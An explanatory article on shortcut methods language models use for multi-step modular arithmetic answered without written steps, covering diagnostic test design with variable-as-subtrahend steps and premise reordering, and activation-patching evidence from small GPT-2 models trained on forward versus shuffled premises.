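# Shortcut solutions to multi-step arithmetic when problem templates and premise order vary

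## Multi-step arithmetic answered without written steps

In multi-step arithmetic, each step after the first uses the result of the one before. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*: if a = 6 + 2, b = a - 3 and c = 4 + b, what is c? The first equation gives a = 8, so b = 8 - 3 = 5 and c = 4 + 5 = 9.

A language model (a program that produces text one piece at a time) can write out those lines of working before it gives the answer, which is called chain of thought. It can also print "9" straight away, with no working before it, which is called a direct answer. Researchers often call the process behind a direct answer implicit reasoning. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines this as multi-step inference carried out entirely in the model's hidden activations, the numbers it computes internally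 and never prints. Chatbots tend to show their working unless told otherwise, so Lin and colleagues instructed them to output only the final result and excluded any reply that contained working from the accuracy figures.

Direct answers take less computation because the model generates less text, but they are usually less accurate. They also give the reader no working to check line by line, although researchers still argue about whether written working reflects how the model really got its answer.

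### Premises, templates and order

Each equation in the problem is a premise, which is a statement of a quantity or a relation between quantities. A premise can also be a sentence. Lin and colleagues also turned their equations into sentences about apples, a style in which "a = 6 + 2" becomes "A's number of apples equals 6 plus 2". The values 8 and 5 are called intermediate values because step-by-step solving produces them before reaching 9.

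The template is the problem without its variable names and numbers: a number plus a number, then that result minus a number, then a number plus the new result. Putting other numbers in the same template makes a new problem, such as a = 7 + 1, b = a - 5, c = 2 + b, where c is 5. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, however, a template includes its numbers, and only the variable names change from copy to copy.

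The premises can appear in the order a solver must use them (forward), in the opposite order (reverse), or in some other order (shuffled).

| Order | Premises as printed |
|---|---|
| Forward | a = 6 + 2, b = a - 3, c = 4 + b |
| Reverse | c = 4 + b, b = a - 3, a = 6 + 2 |
| Shuffled | c = 4 + b, a = 6 + 2, b = a - 3 |

The answer is 9 in every row because exactly one premise defines each variable and all three premises hold at the same time, whatever their order. This differs from a computer program, where a line that uses b before b exists is an error. Someone who gets the reverse version starts at c, sees that it needs b, which needs a, and finds a = 8 in the last premise. They then calculate the same values as before: 8, 5, 9.

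The order of premises doesn't affect a logical conclusion either. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "if A then B", "if B then C" and "A is true", which together imply that C is true in any order. Reordering the sentences of a word problem can change its answer, though, because "he then tripled his money" can mean something else after a different sentence. When Chen and colleagues reordered grade-school word problems, they had to discard those in which no other order preserved the answer.

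Premise order does affect how much a reader has to look back and forth. In forward order, a reader can do each calculation as they reach it, and people tend to prefer problems laid out this way.

### Why a right answer does not show the method

If a model answers 9, the answer alone doesn't show which of three methods it used. It may have found the premise that defines c, traced it back to b and then a, and calculated in the order this gives. It may have ignored the letters and combined the numbers using the signs printed near them, 6 + 2 - 3 + 4 = 9. Or it may have read from left to right with a running total, 8, then 5, then 9, taking every letter to mean "the result so far" without checking which letter it was.

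Reordering this particular problem does not help much. If the premises are printed as a = 6 + 2, c = 4 + b, b = a - 3, the running total goes 8, 12, 9. The 12 is not the value of any variable, but the final answer is still right because adding the numbers with their printed signs gives 6 + 2 + 4 - 3 = 9. The answer to such a problem is always a sum of its numbers with the right signs, and here those are the printed signs. The printed signs are no longer the right ones when a premise subtracts an earlier result from a number, as in b = 3 - a.

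This matters when a benchmark score is read as a measure of reasoning. GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, is among the most widely used benchmarks for this kind of arithmetic. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses it to illustrate how a score comes to support a claim. The ability to be measured is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is exact match, which compares only the final answer with the key. Of the 445 benchmarks the paper reviews, 81.3% use exact match for at least part of the scoring.

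Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for the claim people make with it. A program that only added up numbers according to their printed signs would get full marks on a benchmark made of problems like the one above, but its score would not be evidence that it could work out a value in one step and use it in the next.

Psychological test designers use the term "response process evidence" for what is missing here, which is evidence that the mechanism behind the outputs matches the process assumed when interpreting the score. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Zhicheng Lin (2025), a psychologist and not the Lin of the arithmetic experiments, calls for such evidence in tests of things like personality and moral judgement. The requirement applies equally to arithmetic, and is easier to meet there because the correct process is known exactly.

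*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that benchmarks that score final answers test question-answering ability and do not directly test reasoning. In its experiments, models did very well when they only had to guess whether a proof was correct, and significantly worse when they had to justify the verdict in detail. Bean and colleagues are less critical. They consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but have reservations about extending the claim from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

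The milder view seems right as long as every problem has signs that let a model get the answer by adding up the numbers. But the model's score on those problems doesn't show whether it will fail on problems built differently. A poor result on a new kind of test can also have more than one explanation. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) found that models with strong benchmark records had difficulty with tasks in invented languages. The new tasks might measure some other ability, or the old benchmarks might never have measured reasoning very well. The paper finds the second explanation more plausible for at least some of the benchmarks, but the score gap alone could not show which was right.

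### Three things called a shortcut

The word "shortcut" covers at least three different things in this literature.

Number chaining means adding and subtracting the numbers by the signs printed near them, without working out any intermediate value. Premise order hardly affects the result. Lin and colleagues write the chain for the example as 6 + 2 - 3 + 4 in forward order and 4 - 3 + 6 + 2 in reverse order, and both equal 9.

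A positional pattern relies on where items appear in the text. The main case is the running total. When the premises are in forward order, it passes through the true intermediate values, 8 and 5, so it is a step-by-step calculation, though it ignores the variable names. Lin and colleagues call the forward-order method step-by-step reasoning, but a few lines later they call it a shortcut pattern, because the model doesn't need to track variables when each one must come from the previous step. The choice of label is partly a matter of taste, but the method can go wrong when the premises are reordered.

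A model can also recall an answer because the question, or a near copy, was in its training data. Bean and colleagues point out that models score significantly lower on new questions written to resemble GSM8K, probably because some of the originals leaked into training data. Something similar happens with factual questions. Asked for the capital of the country that contains the Louvre, a model can jump from "Louvre" to "Paris" because the two words often appear together, without first identifying the country as France. Pan and colleagues call such jumps factual shortcuts, and cite work in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three when the shortcuts were removed.

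Detecting recall requires separate checks, such as searches for leaked questions and newly written test sets, and is not covered here. Lin and colleagues chose synthetic arithmetic largely to avoid recall. They also removed test problems whose opening steps, beyond the first, had already appeared in the training set with different letters.

Number chaining and positional patterns are easy to confuse. Pan and colleagues combine them in their summary of Lin and colleagues, describing a single heuristic that treats operations as if their order did not matter, works on fixed templates, and fails when the premise order is random. In Lin and colleagues' own account, the positional pattern depends on a fixed order, while models that chain numbers perform about the same in any order. A tester who only shuffles premises could therefore miss number chaining completely.

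### Remainders and layers

Arithmetic modulo 23 keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so 20 + 5 = 2, 3 - 8 = 18, and every result is a whole number from 0 to 22. Lin and colleagues train their own models on problems of this kind. Each number is then a single token (the unit of text a model reads), and random guessing gives an accuracy of about 4% (1 in 23).

The models are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention first adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a small network then reworks the result. The designers fix the number of layers in advance; the small GPT-2 model that Lin and colleagues train has 12. According to *Supervised Chain of Thought* (2024), the model computes these lists,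 or hidden states, a fixed number of times, however long the input is. A one-token direct answer must therefore come from a single pass through the layers. A model that writes "a = 8" can use the 8 as input to another pass, so writing out steps gives it more computation.

According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a transformer that answers without intermediate tokens can solve only problems in a fairly small class called TC<sup>0</sup>, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can handle at any input length. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) reports that with T written steps, a transformer with a constant number of layers can simulate any logic circuit of size T.

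*Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) shows that a model need not use one layer per step, so a 12-layer model is not necessarily limited to 12 steps. Layers can join neighbouring links of a chain into pairs, then join the pairs, so that the number of links covered doubles each time, and a favourable order of the premises can increase it further. For the task of following a chain of k links, the paper cites a construction that needs ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, or five layers for eight links. These results describe what a transformer could do with suitable weights and don't establish whether training ever finds such weights.

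Still, they are enough to show that the layer limit alone does not force a model to take a shortcut on a three-step problem. The limit matters more as problems require more steps. It also makes premise order matter to the model, even though order makes no difference mathematically, because a token can take in information only from tokens before it. In the reverse version of the example, the model reaches "c = 4 + b" before any premise that determines b, so it has to combine the premises at a later token, with the same number of layers.

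A model that prints 9 could therefore have solved the problem properly, but it could also have reached 9 without doing so. This example can't show which method the model used, because every method gives 9. Distinguishing them requires problems on which the methods give different answers.

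## Choosing problems on which shortcuts and correct methods disagree

A diagnostic problem is one on which the candidate methods give different answers. A small change to an ordinary problem is often enough to make one. In the example a = 6 + 2, b = a - 3, c = 4 + b, the second equation can be changed to b = 3 - a, which makes the variable a the subtrahend, the quantity being subtracted. Lin and colleagues call language models' difficulty with such steps the "Variable as Subtrahend Plight". School algebra can be used to work out why these steps matter and which wrong answer each shortcut should produce.

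### The answer is a signed sum

After the first equation, every step combines one earlier result, v, with one new number, k, in one of four forms: v + k, k + v, v - k or k - v. Only k - v reverses the sign of v. The other three add k to v or subtract k from it.

To see what that reversal does to the numbers further back, replace each variable with its definition. For a = 6 + 2, b = 3 - a, c = 4 + b:

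c = 4 + (3 - (6 + 2)) = 4 + 3 - 6 - 2 = -1

The 6 and the 2 have plus signs on the page but count negatively in the answer, because the step 3 - a comes after them. If the last equation is c = 4 - b instead, there are two reversals:

c = 4 - (3 - (6 + 2)) = 4 - 3 + 6 + 2 = 9

Here the 3 goes through one reversal and becomes negative. The 6 and the 2 go through two, which cancel out.

The general rule is that each number keeps its printed sign, multiplied by -1 for every later step that has the variable as subtrahend. In symbols, if n<sub>i</sub> is a number, p<sub>i</sub> is its printed sign (+1 or -1) and m<sub>i</sub> is the number of later steps with a variable as subtrahend, then

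answer = Σ p<sub>i</sub> · (-1)<sup>m<sub>i</sub></sup> · n<sub>i</sub>

A step does not reverse its own number, so the 3 in 3 - a is still positive at that point.

If no step subtracts a variable, every m<sub>i</sub> is 0 and the answer is the sum of the numbers with their printed signs. Number chaining then gives the correct answer for any numbers, any problem length and any premise order. On these problems it is a valid method that takes less computation, and it becomes a mistake only when a model carries it over to problems with k - v steps.

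Once there are such steps, "later" in the rule means later in the chain of definitions, which is not always later on the page. In the shuffled version c = 4 + b, a = 6 + 2, b = 3 - a, the subtrahend step comes last in the text but still reverses only the signs of the 6 and the 2. The 4 stays positive because it joins the calculation after b. Someone who went by position on the page would also reverse the 4 and get 3 - 4 - 6 - 2 = -9 instead of the correct answer, -1.

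When premises are shuffled, a solver needs the variable names to get the signs right. A three-step problem requires only one name match, between the variable in the question and the left-hand side of an equation. That equation is the end of the chain, the equation with no variables on its right-hand side is the start, and the remaining equation is the middle. A four-step problem has two middle equations, and only their variable names show which comes first. In a = 6 + 2, b = 3 - a, c = b + 1, d = 5 - c, the values are 8, -5, -4 and 9. A solver who put the two middle equations in the wrong order would get 8 + 1 = 9, then 3 - 9 = -6, then 5 + 6 = 11.

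### Four candidate methods

Predicting a method's answer requires a definition precise enough to follow by hand. Number chaining, for example, can be applied to b = 3 - a in two ways.

Printed-sign chaining ignores the variables and gives every number the sign directly in front of it, or a plus if there is none. On 3 - a it adds 3, just as it would on 3 + a.

Own-operator chaining also ignores the variables, but it applies each equation's operator to the number in it, whether the number comes before or after the operator. (In the opening equation, a = 6 + 2, the 6 counts as positive and the 2 takes the operator.) Given 3 - a, it subtracts 3, as if the expression were a - 3. The shortcut in effect ignores the order of the operands, which Lin and colleagues point out matters for subtraction but not for addition.

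The running-total shortcut treats every variable as "the result so far", which works when the equations are in forward order. In other orders, a variable can appear before there is any result, and an equation such as a = 6 + 2 can appear in the middle of the text. We assume that an undefined variable counts as 0 and that an equation with no variables on its right-hand side restarts the total, but a model might handle these cases differently.

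Name-following traces the definitions back from the question before it calculates, and is correct on every problem.

### Three worked problems

The problems below all start from a = 6 + 2.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Problem C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other premises | b = a - 3, c = 4 + b | b = 3 - a, c = 4 + b | b = 3 - a, c = 4 - b |
| Name-following, any order (correct) | 9 | -1 | 9 |
| Printed-sign chaining, any order | 9 | 15 | 15 |
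| Own-operator chaining, any order | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Running total, forward order | 9 | -1 | 9 |
| Running total, reverse order | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Running total, order c, a, b | 5 | -5 | -5 |

In problem B, for example, printed-sign chaining calculates 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15 and own-operator chaining calculates 6 + 2 - 3 + 4 = 9. In reverse order, the running total on problem B starts at 4 + 0 = 4, becomes 3 - 4 = -1, and is then replaced by a = 6 + 2 = 8. It ends at 8 on all three problems because the equation without variables comes last and replaces the earlier total. Working modulo 23 turns -1 into 22 and -5 into 18 but doesn't make any two different answers in a column equal.

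Problem A in reverse order separates chaining, which still gives 9, from the running total, which gives 8. It can't separate chaining from name-following. Problem B in forward order separates chaining from the correct answer, but the running total is also correct there. Problem B in reverse order separates all four methods, which give -1, 15, 9 and 8.

Problem B is also the safer choice if the assumptions about the running total are wrong. If an equation without variables adds to the total instead of restarting it, the running total in reverse order goes 4, 1, 9 on problem A, which is correct and looks just like chaining. On problem B it goes 4, -1, 7, and the final 7 still differs from the other three answers.

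When Lin and colleagues test general language models, they always shuffle the steps into the same order: third, first, second. They don't use a random order because it could turn out to be the forward or the reverse one. The fixed order also avoids starting with a = 6 + 2, which is useful because keeping a running total still gives the right answer to problem A in any order that starts with that step.

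Another variation asks for b instead of c. The answer to problem A is then 5, but a method that always uses every number still gives 9. Even with the premises in forward order, this tests whether the model uses the name in the question.

### What accuracy alone can tell

Across a set of problems the methods predict different patterns of accuracy.

| Method | Putting the premises in another order | Adding steps with a variable as subtrahend |
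|---|---|---|
| Printed-sign chaining | No effect | Wrong, apart from accidental matches |
| Own-operator chaining | No effect | Wrong, apart from accidental matches |
| Running total | Right in forward order, mostly wrong in others | No effect in forward order |
| Name-following | No effect | No effect |

A tester therefore has to vary both things. Shuffling alone misses number chaining, and subtrahend steps in forward order alone miss the running total.

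Falling accuracy is consistent with the shortcut but doesn't prove that a model uses it. A model that follows names can also make more mistakes on 3 - a than on a - 3, or run out of layers when the premises come in an awkward order. The wrong answers are more informative. If a model that fails problem B mostly prints 15, printed-sign chaining is a good explanation, and if it mostly prints 9, own-operator chaining is. Errors spread over many values suggest something else, such as guessing or a calculation that breaks down partway.

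Even if a model's answers match own-operator chaining perfectly, they can't establish that the model had no intermediate values. A model could work out a = 8, misread 3 - a as a - 3, and get b = 5 and then c = 9. This is step-by-step work with a sign error, and it gives the same answer as own-operator chaining. The two will agree on every problem in forward order, because own-operator chaining amounts to reading k - v as v - k. A match can therefore establish only that the model got the signs wrong in a particular way.

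### Accidental matches

A wrong method sometimes gives the right answer on a problem meant to detect it. The prompt that Lin and colleagues publish to show how they questioned general language models includes an example: a = 4 + 14, c = a - 12, s = 6 - c. The values are 18, 6 and 0. Own-operator chaining gives 4 + 14 - 12 - 6, which is also 0. Printed-sign chaining gives 12, so it is the only one of the two versions of chaining that this problem detects.

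The signed sum shows when this happens. If exactly one step has a variable as subtrahend, printed-sign chaining is off by twice the value subtracted in that step. In problem B that value is 8, so the method gives 15 instead of -1, an error of 16. Own-operator chaining is off by twice the absolute value of the step's result. In problem B the result is -5, so the method gives 9 instead of -1, an error of 10. Printed-sign chaining therefore gives the right answer only when the subtracted value is 0, and own-operator chaining only when the step's result is 0, as with 6 - c when c is 6.

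Problems on which a shortcut gets only the sign wrong can also cause trouble. Own-operator chaining always does this when the only subtrahend step is the last one. With 9 in place of the 6 in the example, the correct answer is 3, but own-operator chaining gives 4 + 14 - 12 - 9 = -3. Lin and colleagues restrict these tests to problems whose intermediate values lie between 0 and 22, so that general models do not have to work with remainders. That restriction is sensible, but a model could learn that answers are never negative, or infer it from a problem about counting apples, and then drop the minus sign and be right every time. It is therefore better to put a lone subtrahend step before the last step.

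The shortcuts match the correct answer less often when two steps of a three-step problem subtract a variable, as in problem C, where the correct answer is 9. Printed-sign chaining is then off by twice the number in the middle step, so it gives 15 in problem C, where that number is 3. Own-operator chaining is off by twice the number in the last step, so it gives 1, because that number is 4. Each shortcut can match the correct answer only when the number in that step is zero, so leaving out zeros removes both kinds of match.

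In arithmetic modulo 23 the same conditions apply to remainders, so if the values are spread evenly, the answers match by accident in about 1 problem in 23. The shortcut gets many more correct answers from problems that aren't diagnostic. Lin and colleagues' generator is equally likely to pick plus or minus, and equally likely to put the variable before or after the operator, so a quarter of the steps after the first have a variable as subtrahend. A three-step problem has two steps after the first, and the chance that neither has a variable as subtrahend is 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%. Printed-sign chaining would get all of those problems right. Counting accidental matches, it would score about 58% on a random set of three-step problems without working out any intermediate values.

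### Correct methods that skip the intermediate values

A model could pass every test, including subtrahend steps, reverse order and shuffled order, with no accidental matches. It would have the signs right and would have used the names where the order required it, but it might still not have worked out 8, then -5, then -1.

One alternative is to combine the equations algebraically. The equations b = 3 - a and c = 4 + b combine into c = 7 - a before a is known. Substituting a = 8 then gives -1 without computing b. In problem C, the same two premises combine into c = a + 1. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, call this the associative algorithm. It applies the layer-saving trick to arithmetic by joining links into pairs and then joining the pairs.

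An even shallower method treats all the steps at once. Modulo 23, the possible values lie on a circle with 23 positions, and adding or subtracting a number moves along the circle. A step such as 3 - a first reflects the circle, sending every value to its negative, and then moves along it. These moves form a dihedral group, the group of rotations and reflections of a regular polygon, here with 23 sides. Order matters in this group, because reversing the sign and then adding 3 turns x into 3 - x, while adding 3 and then reversing the sign turns x into -x - 3. But the group is solvable, which means that it can be built up in stages from parts in which order does not matter, here the sign reversals and the additions.

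Solvability makes a shallow method possible. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) study how few layers a transformer needs to reproduce the state changes of a finite-state system as it processes a sequence of inputs. A number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length is always enough. If the system is solvable, a fixed number is enough for any length. No fixed number is enough for the other systems, unless two classes of problems that most theorists think are different turn out to be the same.

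Their example is a car that moves around a circular track and receives two kinds of instruction, to advance some distance or to reverse direction. One way to find its position is to follow it move by move. The parallel way is to count the reversals before each advance, which gives the direction of travel, then mark each advance as positive or negative and add them up.

For the arithmetic problems it works like this:

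1. For each step, count the subtrahend steps up to and including it. In problem B the counts are 0, 1 and 1.
2. Reverse the sign of a step's number or numbers if its count is odd, and add everything up. In problem B this gives (6 + 2) - 3 - 4 = 1.
3. Reverse the total if the final count is odd. In problem B it is, so the answer is -1.

Problem C has counts of 0, 1 and 2, and the sum is (6 + 2) - 3 + 4 = 9, which needs no reversal at the end. The method has a final reversal step because it counts the reversals up to each step, while the signed sum depends on the reversals after each step.

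In the parallel method, no step depends on the result of another. In Liu and colleagues' construction, the dihedral case takes four layers: one to count reversals, one to add, and two to convert the signs and convert them back. The small GPT-2 model in Lin and colleagues' experiments has 12 layers. This comparison somewhat favors the parallel method, because the construction receives each step as a single token in forward order. A model that reads equations needs more layers to put each one together, and still more to follow the names if the premises are shuffled.

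Intermediate values can appear in such a model. Liu and colleagues' networks give the state after every input, so they produce all the partial sums, but they do so at the same time, without computing any sum from the one before. A model that has to give only the final answer needs only the final sum.

Liu and colleagues call these methods shortcuts, meaning any solution whose depth grows more slowly than the length of the input. This is yet another sense of the word, and it differs from the one that covers number chaining because the solutions in their proofs are correct on every input.

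A shortcut can exist without training finding it. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 100-input sequences from 19 such systems. On each system, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy. These models had too few layers to have used one for each step. Li and colleagues trained models to work out the order of objects after a series of rearrangements. Rearrangements of three objects form the smallest dihedral group in which order matters, so a fixed number of layers would be enough for them. Yet the models learned either the associative algorithm or a variant that first finds out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which corresponds to counting the sign reversals. They showed no sign of step-by-step simulation or of the fully parallel method.

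*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) includes a task based on a solvable group, A<sub>4</sub> × Z<sub>5</sub>, that a shallow network could in principle get right every time. Four-layer models answering without written steps reached only 25% accuracy on sequences of 128 elements. They had learned the part of the task that counting can solve and were guessing the rest. A model that passes the tests may be using the parallel method, but the fact that the method exists in theory is weak evidence that a particular model uses it.

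A learned parallel method can also fail in a way that resembles number chaining. Liu and colleagues found that their models' accuracy fell when the mix of inputs changed or the sequences grew longer than in training. On a simple odd-or-even task, the errors were associated with counts that were rare in the training data. Templates with many subtrahend steps are also rare in Lin and colleagues' training data. Their recipe produces 25,000 five-step templates, and each of the four later steps has a one-in-four chance of being a subtrahend step, so only about 100 templates have four. A model that counted sign reversals correctly up to two or three could fail on four because it had so few training examples. A drop in accuracy as subtrahend steps accumulate would then be weak evidence of chaining, unless the wrong answers are the ones that chaining predicts.

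### Building a balanced test set

A random generator produces too many problems that shortcuts can solve and too few with several subtrahend steps, so it is better to fill the categories deliberately.

1. Fix the number of steps. Three is the smallest number that allows two subtrahend steps, and Lin and colleagues used three for general models because four proved too hard for them to answer directly. A test of name-following should also include problems with at least four steps, if the model can manage them at all.

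2. For each length, write the same number of problems for every possible count of subtrahend steps, from none up to one less than the number of steps. Lin and colleagues wrote 100 for each count. With 100 problems, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is enough to see a collapse but not a slight decline. Vary which steps are the subtrahend steps, and keep a lone one away from the end.

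3. Make the groups alike in other respects. Problem B contains a negative intermediate value and problem A does not, so a model could fail B simply because it handles negative numbers badly. The premises a = 6 + 2, b = 13 - a, c = 4 + b avoid this, since their values are 8, 5 and 9, as in problem A. With c = 14 - b as the last premise there are two subtrahend steps and the values are still 8, 5 and 9. The group without subtrahend steps should contain as many minus signs as the others, in steps such as a - 3. It should also include steps such as 4 + b, where the variable comes after the operator but keeps its sign.

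4. Replace the variable names with random letters. If the names always run a, b, c, the alphabet gives away the order of calculation and a model can sort shuffled premises without reading the definitions. Lin and colleagues randomise the letters for this reason.

5. Print each problem in forward, reverse and shuffled order, so that the only difference between the versions is the order. The shuffled version should not begin with the equation that has no variables.

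6. Calculate what every candidate method would answer for every version. Where a shortcut is not correct by design, discard any problem on which it happens to be right, and discard it from all three orders so that the sets still correspond. By design, chaining is correct when there are no subtrahend steps, and the running total is correct in forward order. Those problems stay in as a control, because a model that fails them has trouble with the arithmetic itself. For the rest, it helps if the wrong methods also differ from one another.

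7. Save the number that the model prints as well as whether it was right, and compare the errors with the predicted wrong answers. Under arithmetic modulo 23, an error that is equally likely to be any of the 22 wrong values will agree with a given prediction about 5% of the time, so a much higher rate of agreement is evidence that the model made that particular sign error.

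## Training a small model on fixed and on shuffled premises

In a study published in the 2025 *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, Lin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on problems they had generated themselves. They therefore knew exactly which problems the models had practised on, information that outsiders don't have about companies' large language models. One model saw only problems with the premises in forward order, and another saw the same problems with the premises shuffled. The forward-trained model learned to solve nearly all the problems. The shuffled-trained model got most of the longer ones wrong, and Lin and colleagues concluded that it had learned to chain numbers instead of working out intermediate values. The evidence about the forward-trained model is fairly solid, but the accuracy figures don't fully support the conclusion about the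 shuffled-trained model.

### The training problems

Both models are 12-layer versions of GPT-2 that start with random weights. Lin and colleagues' only change to the design was to use rotary position embeddings, which encode the positions of tokens relative to one another. They did this to help the model with problems longer than those it trained on.

The problems use addition and subtraction modulo 23 and have one to five steps. For one-step problems, the training set contains all 1,058 possible sums and differences of two numbers (23 × 23 × 2). For each length from two to five steps, it contains 25,000 random templates with the numbers filled in. Each template appears with two different sets of random letters, for a total of about 202,000 problems.

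The model needed two sets of letters per template to solve new problems. In early experiments with one set per template, it failed even on problems that repeated a training template with other letters. Changing the learning rate and other training settings did not help. With the second set, the model could solve these problems and ones with new templates. A small gap in the training data can therefore make a model fail, and a similar gap might explain why the model trained on shuffled premises fails.

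The longer problems are far too numerous to memorise. There are 97,336 possible two-step templates, because each of the 1,058 first steps can precede 92 second steps (four forms times 23 numbers). The training set covers about a quarter of them. It covers one in three million of the roughly 76 billion five-step templates.

A model might still memorise the opening of a problem and calculate only the end. Suppose the training set contains f = 1 + 2, s = 3 - f. A model that remembers the result, 0, could solve a = 1 + 2, b = 3 - a, c = b + 5 with a single addition. The filter on the test set removes such problems.

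### Results in forward order

The forward-trained model reached 100% accuracy on new problems of up to five steps. It also reached 99% on six-step problems and nearly 90% on seven-step problems, although its training data included no problems of either length.

The model's accuracy hardly depended on how many steps subtracted a variable, even in seven-step problems. That rules out number chaining, which would solve only about 21% of random seven-step problems. Three candidates remain: a running total, name-following, and the parallel method that counts sign reversals and adds everything up at once. All three give correct answers on forward-order problems, so accuracy can't distinguish them there, and Lin and colleagues therefore examined the model's internals.

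### How activation patching works

Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from another input to see whether the output changes. It takes three runs of the model.

1. In the clean run, the model receives an ordinary problem, such as a = 1 + 4, d = 5 - a, c = 1 + d. The values are 5, 0 and 1, so the correct answer is 1.
2. In the corrupted run, the model receives a problem that differs in one place, such as a = 6 + 4 with the other premises unchanged. The answer is now 19. The researcher saves the hidden states from this run for every token and layer.
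3. In the patched run, the model receives the first problem again, but at one chosen layer and token the researcher overwrites the hidden state with the saved one. The later layers then calculate from the replacement.

The researcher compares the scores that the model gives to the correct answer of the first problem. Models choose their output by giving every possible token a score called a logit, and the patching effect is the share of the correct token's logit that the replacement removes:

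patching effect = (logit in clean run - logit in patched run) / logit in clean run

If the correct answer's logit drops from 20 to 5, for example, the effect is 0.75. Repeating the patched run for every layer and token shows which locations affect that logit.

A place shows an effect only if it holds information that differs between the two problems and that the model later uses. If the problems differ only in their first number, the map shows where the model holds that number and whatever it calculates from it. A token whose hidden state is the same in both runs shows no effect, even if the model needs it to solve the problem.

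Lin and colleagues averaged their maps over 100 problems. Overwriting one hidden state at a time had only marginal effects, so they overwrote blocks of four, across two neighbouring layers and two neighbouring tokens. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared patching several neighbouring layers together with patching them singly and adding up the effects. Joint patching typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the summed effects, and tended to make weak localisation look stronger. The maps may therefore make the model's computation look more localised than it is, although Lin and colleagues found broadly the same flow of information with blocks of other sizes.

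### Tracing the intermediate values

When Lin and colleagues changed the first number of a problem, the effects were concentrated at the end of each step and formed a diagonal. The end of the first step mattered in the earlier layers, and the end of each later step mattered somewhat deeper, down to the answer. Changing the first operator gave a similar diagonal.

A step-by-step calculation should produce this result. The result is hard to reconcile with the fully parallel method, in which the first number goes into the final sum without passing through the intermediate results. With that method, overwriting the ends of the middle steps would not change the answer.

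The diagonal shows where the information travels, but the end of the second step might hold the value of the second variable or something else that depends on the first number. To find out which, Lin and colleagues changed the numbers in the first two steps in two ways, one of which kept the second variable's value the same. They illustrate this with the following problems.

| | Premises | a | d | c |
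|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d | 10 | 15 | 16 |
| Same value of d | a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10, c = 1 + d | 5 | 15 | 16 |
| Different value of d | a = 4 + 1, d = a + 4, c = 1 + d | 5 | 9 | 10 |

If the model computes d and passes on only that value, hidden states from the "same value" problem should make no difference after the second step, because they contain the same 15. The results fit this prediction. The effects faded between the second and third steps when d had the same value, but continued through the rest of the problem when its value was different.

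The control does not rule out a hidden state that held the numbers 4, 1 and 10 together without having added them, because that state would also lead to 15 and show no effect. A further test makes this possibility less likely.

Lin and colleagues limited how far back each token could attend. A step such as "d = a + 5," is six tokens long, counting the comma. With an attention window of six, each token could attend only to itself and the five before it. Accuracy on five-step problems collapsed with this window and recovered rapidly once the window was larger than six.

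Six is the critical window size because each comma is six tokens after the previous one, so a window of six stops just short of the previous comma and a window of seven includes it. If the model stores each result at the end of a step and retrieves it at the end of the next, seven is the smallest window that allows this. A model that collected all the numbers at the end of the problem would need a much longer window. Information from outside the window can still reach a token over several layers, because a token can pass on in one layer what it received in the layer before. The test shows that the trained model depends on looking back into the previous step and doesn't need to look much further in any one layer.

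Lin and colleagues also separately patched each layer's attention and the small network that processes each token by itself. Attention mattered most in the middle layers, and the small networks mattered most in the early and final ones. They infer that attention carries the intermediate values from step to step, and that the small networks prepare the numbers and operators at the start and strengthen the right answer at the end.

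The three tests together are good evidence that the forward-trained model computes intermediate values in sequence, but not that it tracks variable names, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge is unnecessary in forward order. Keeping a running total would produce the same accuracy, diagonal and response to the attention window. Distinguishing the two methods would require testing this model on reversed or shuffled problems.

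### Results in shuffled order

For the other model, Lin and colleagues kept the same templates but printed each in up to five different orders. That made about 850,000 problems, roughly four times as many as in the forward-order set. A five-step problem has 120 possible orders. In preliminary trials with a larger version of GPT-2, they also tried including every order, which made 7.6 million problems. That model soon overfitted, meaning it kept improving on its training problems but not on new ones.

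The accuracy of the model trained on shuffled premises depended heavily on the number of steps. In the table, "random" means that each test problem has its premises in a random order, which can be forward or reverse by chance.

| Steps | Forward | Reverse | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

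The shuffled-trained model did only slightly better on problems printed in forward order than on the others, although the forward-trained model solved 99% of six-step problems in that order. The shuffled-trained model was therefore not simply keeping a running total.

Lin and colleagues then sorted the problems by the number of steps with a variable as subtrahend. Each figure is based on 100 problems.

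| Steps | Order | 0 subtrahend steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Forward | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.35 | | |
| 3 | Reverse | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.15 | | |
| 3 | Random | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.26 | | |
| 4 | Forward | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.12 | |
| 4 | Reverse | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.10 | |
| 4 | Random | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.08 | |
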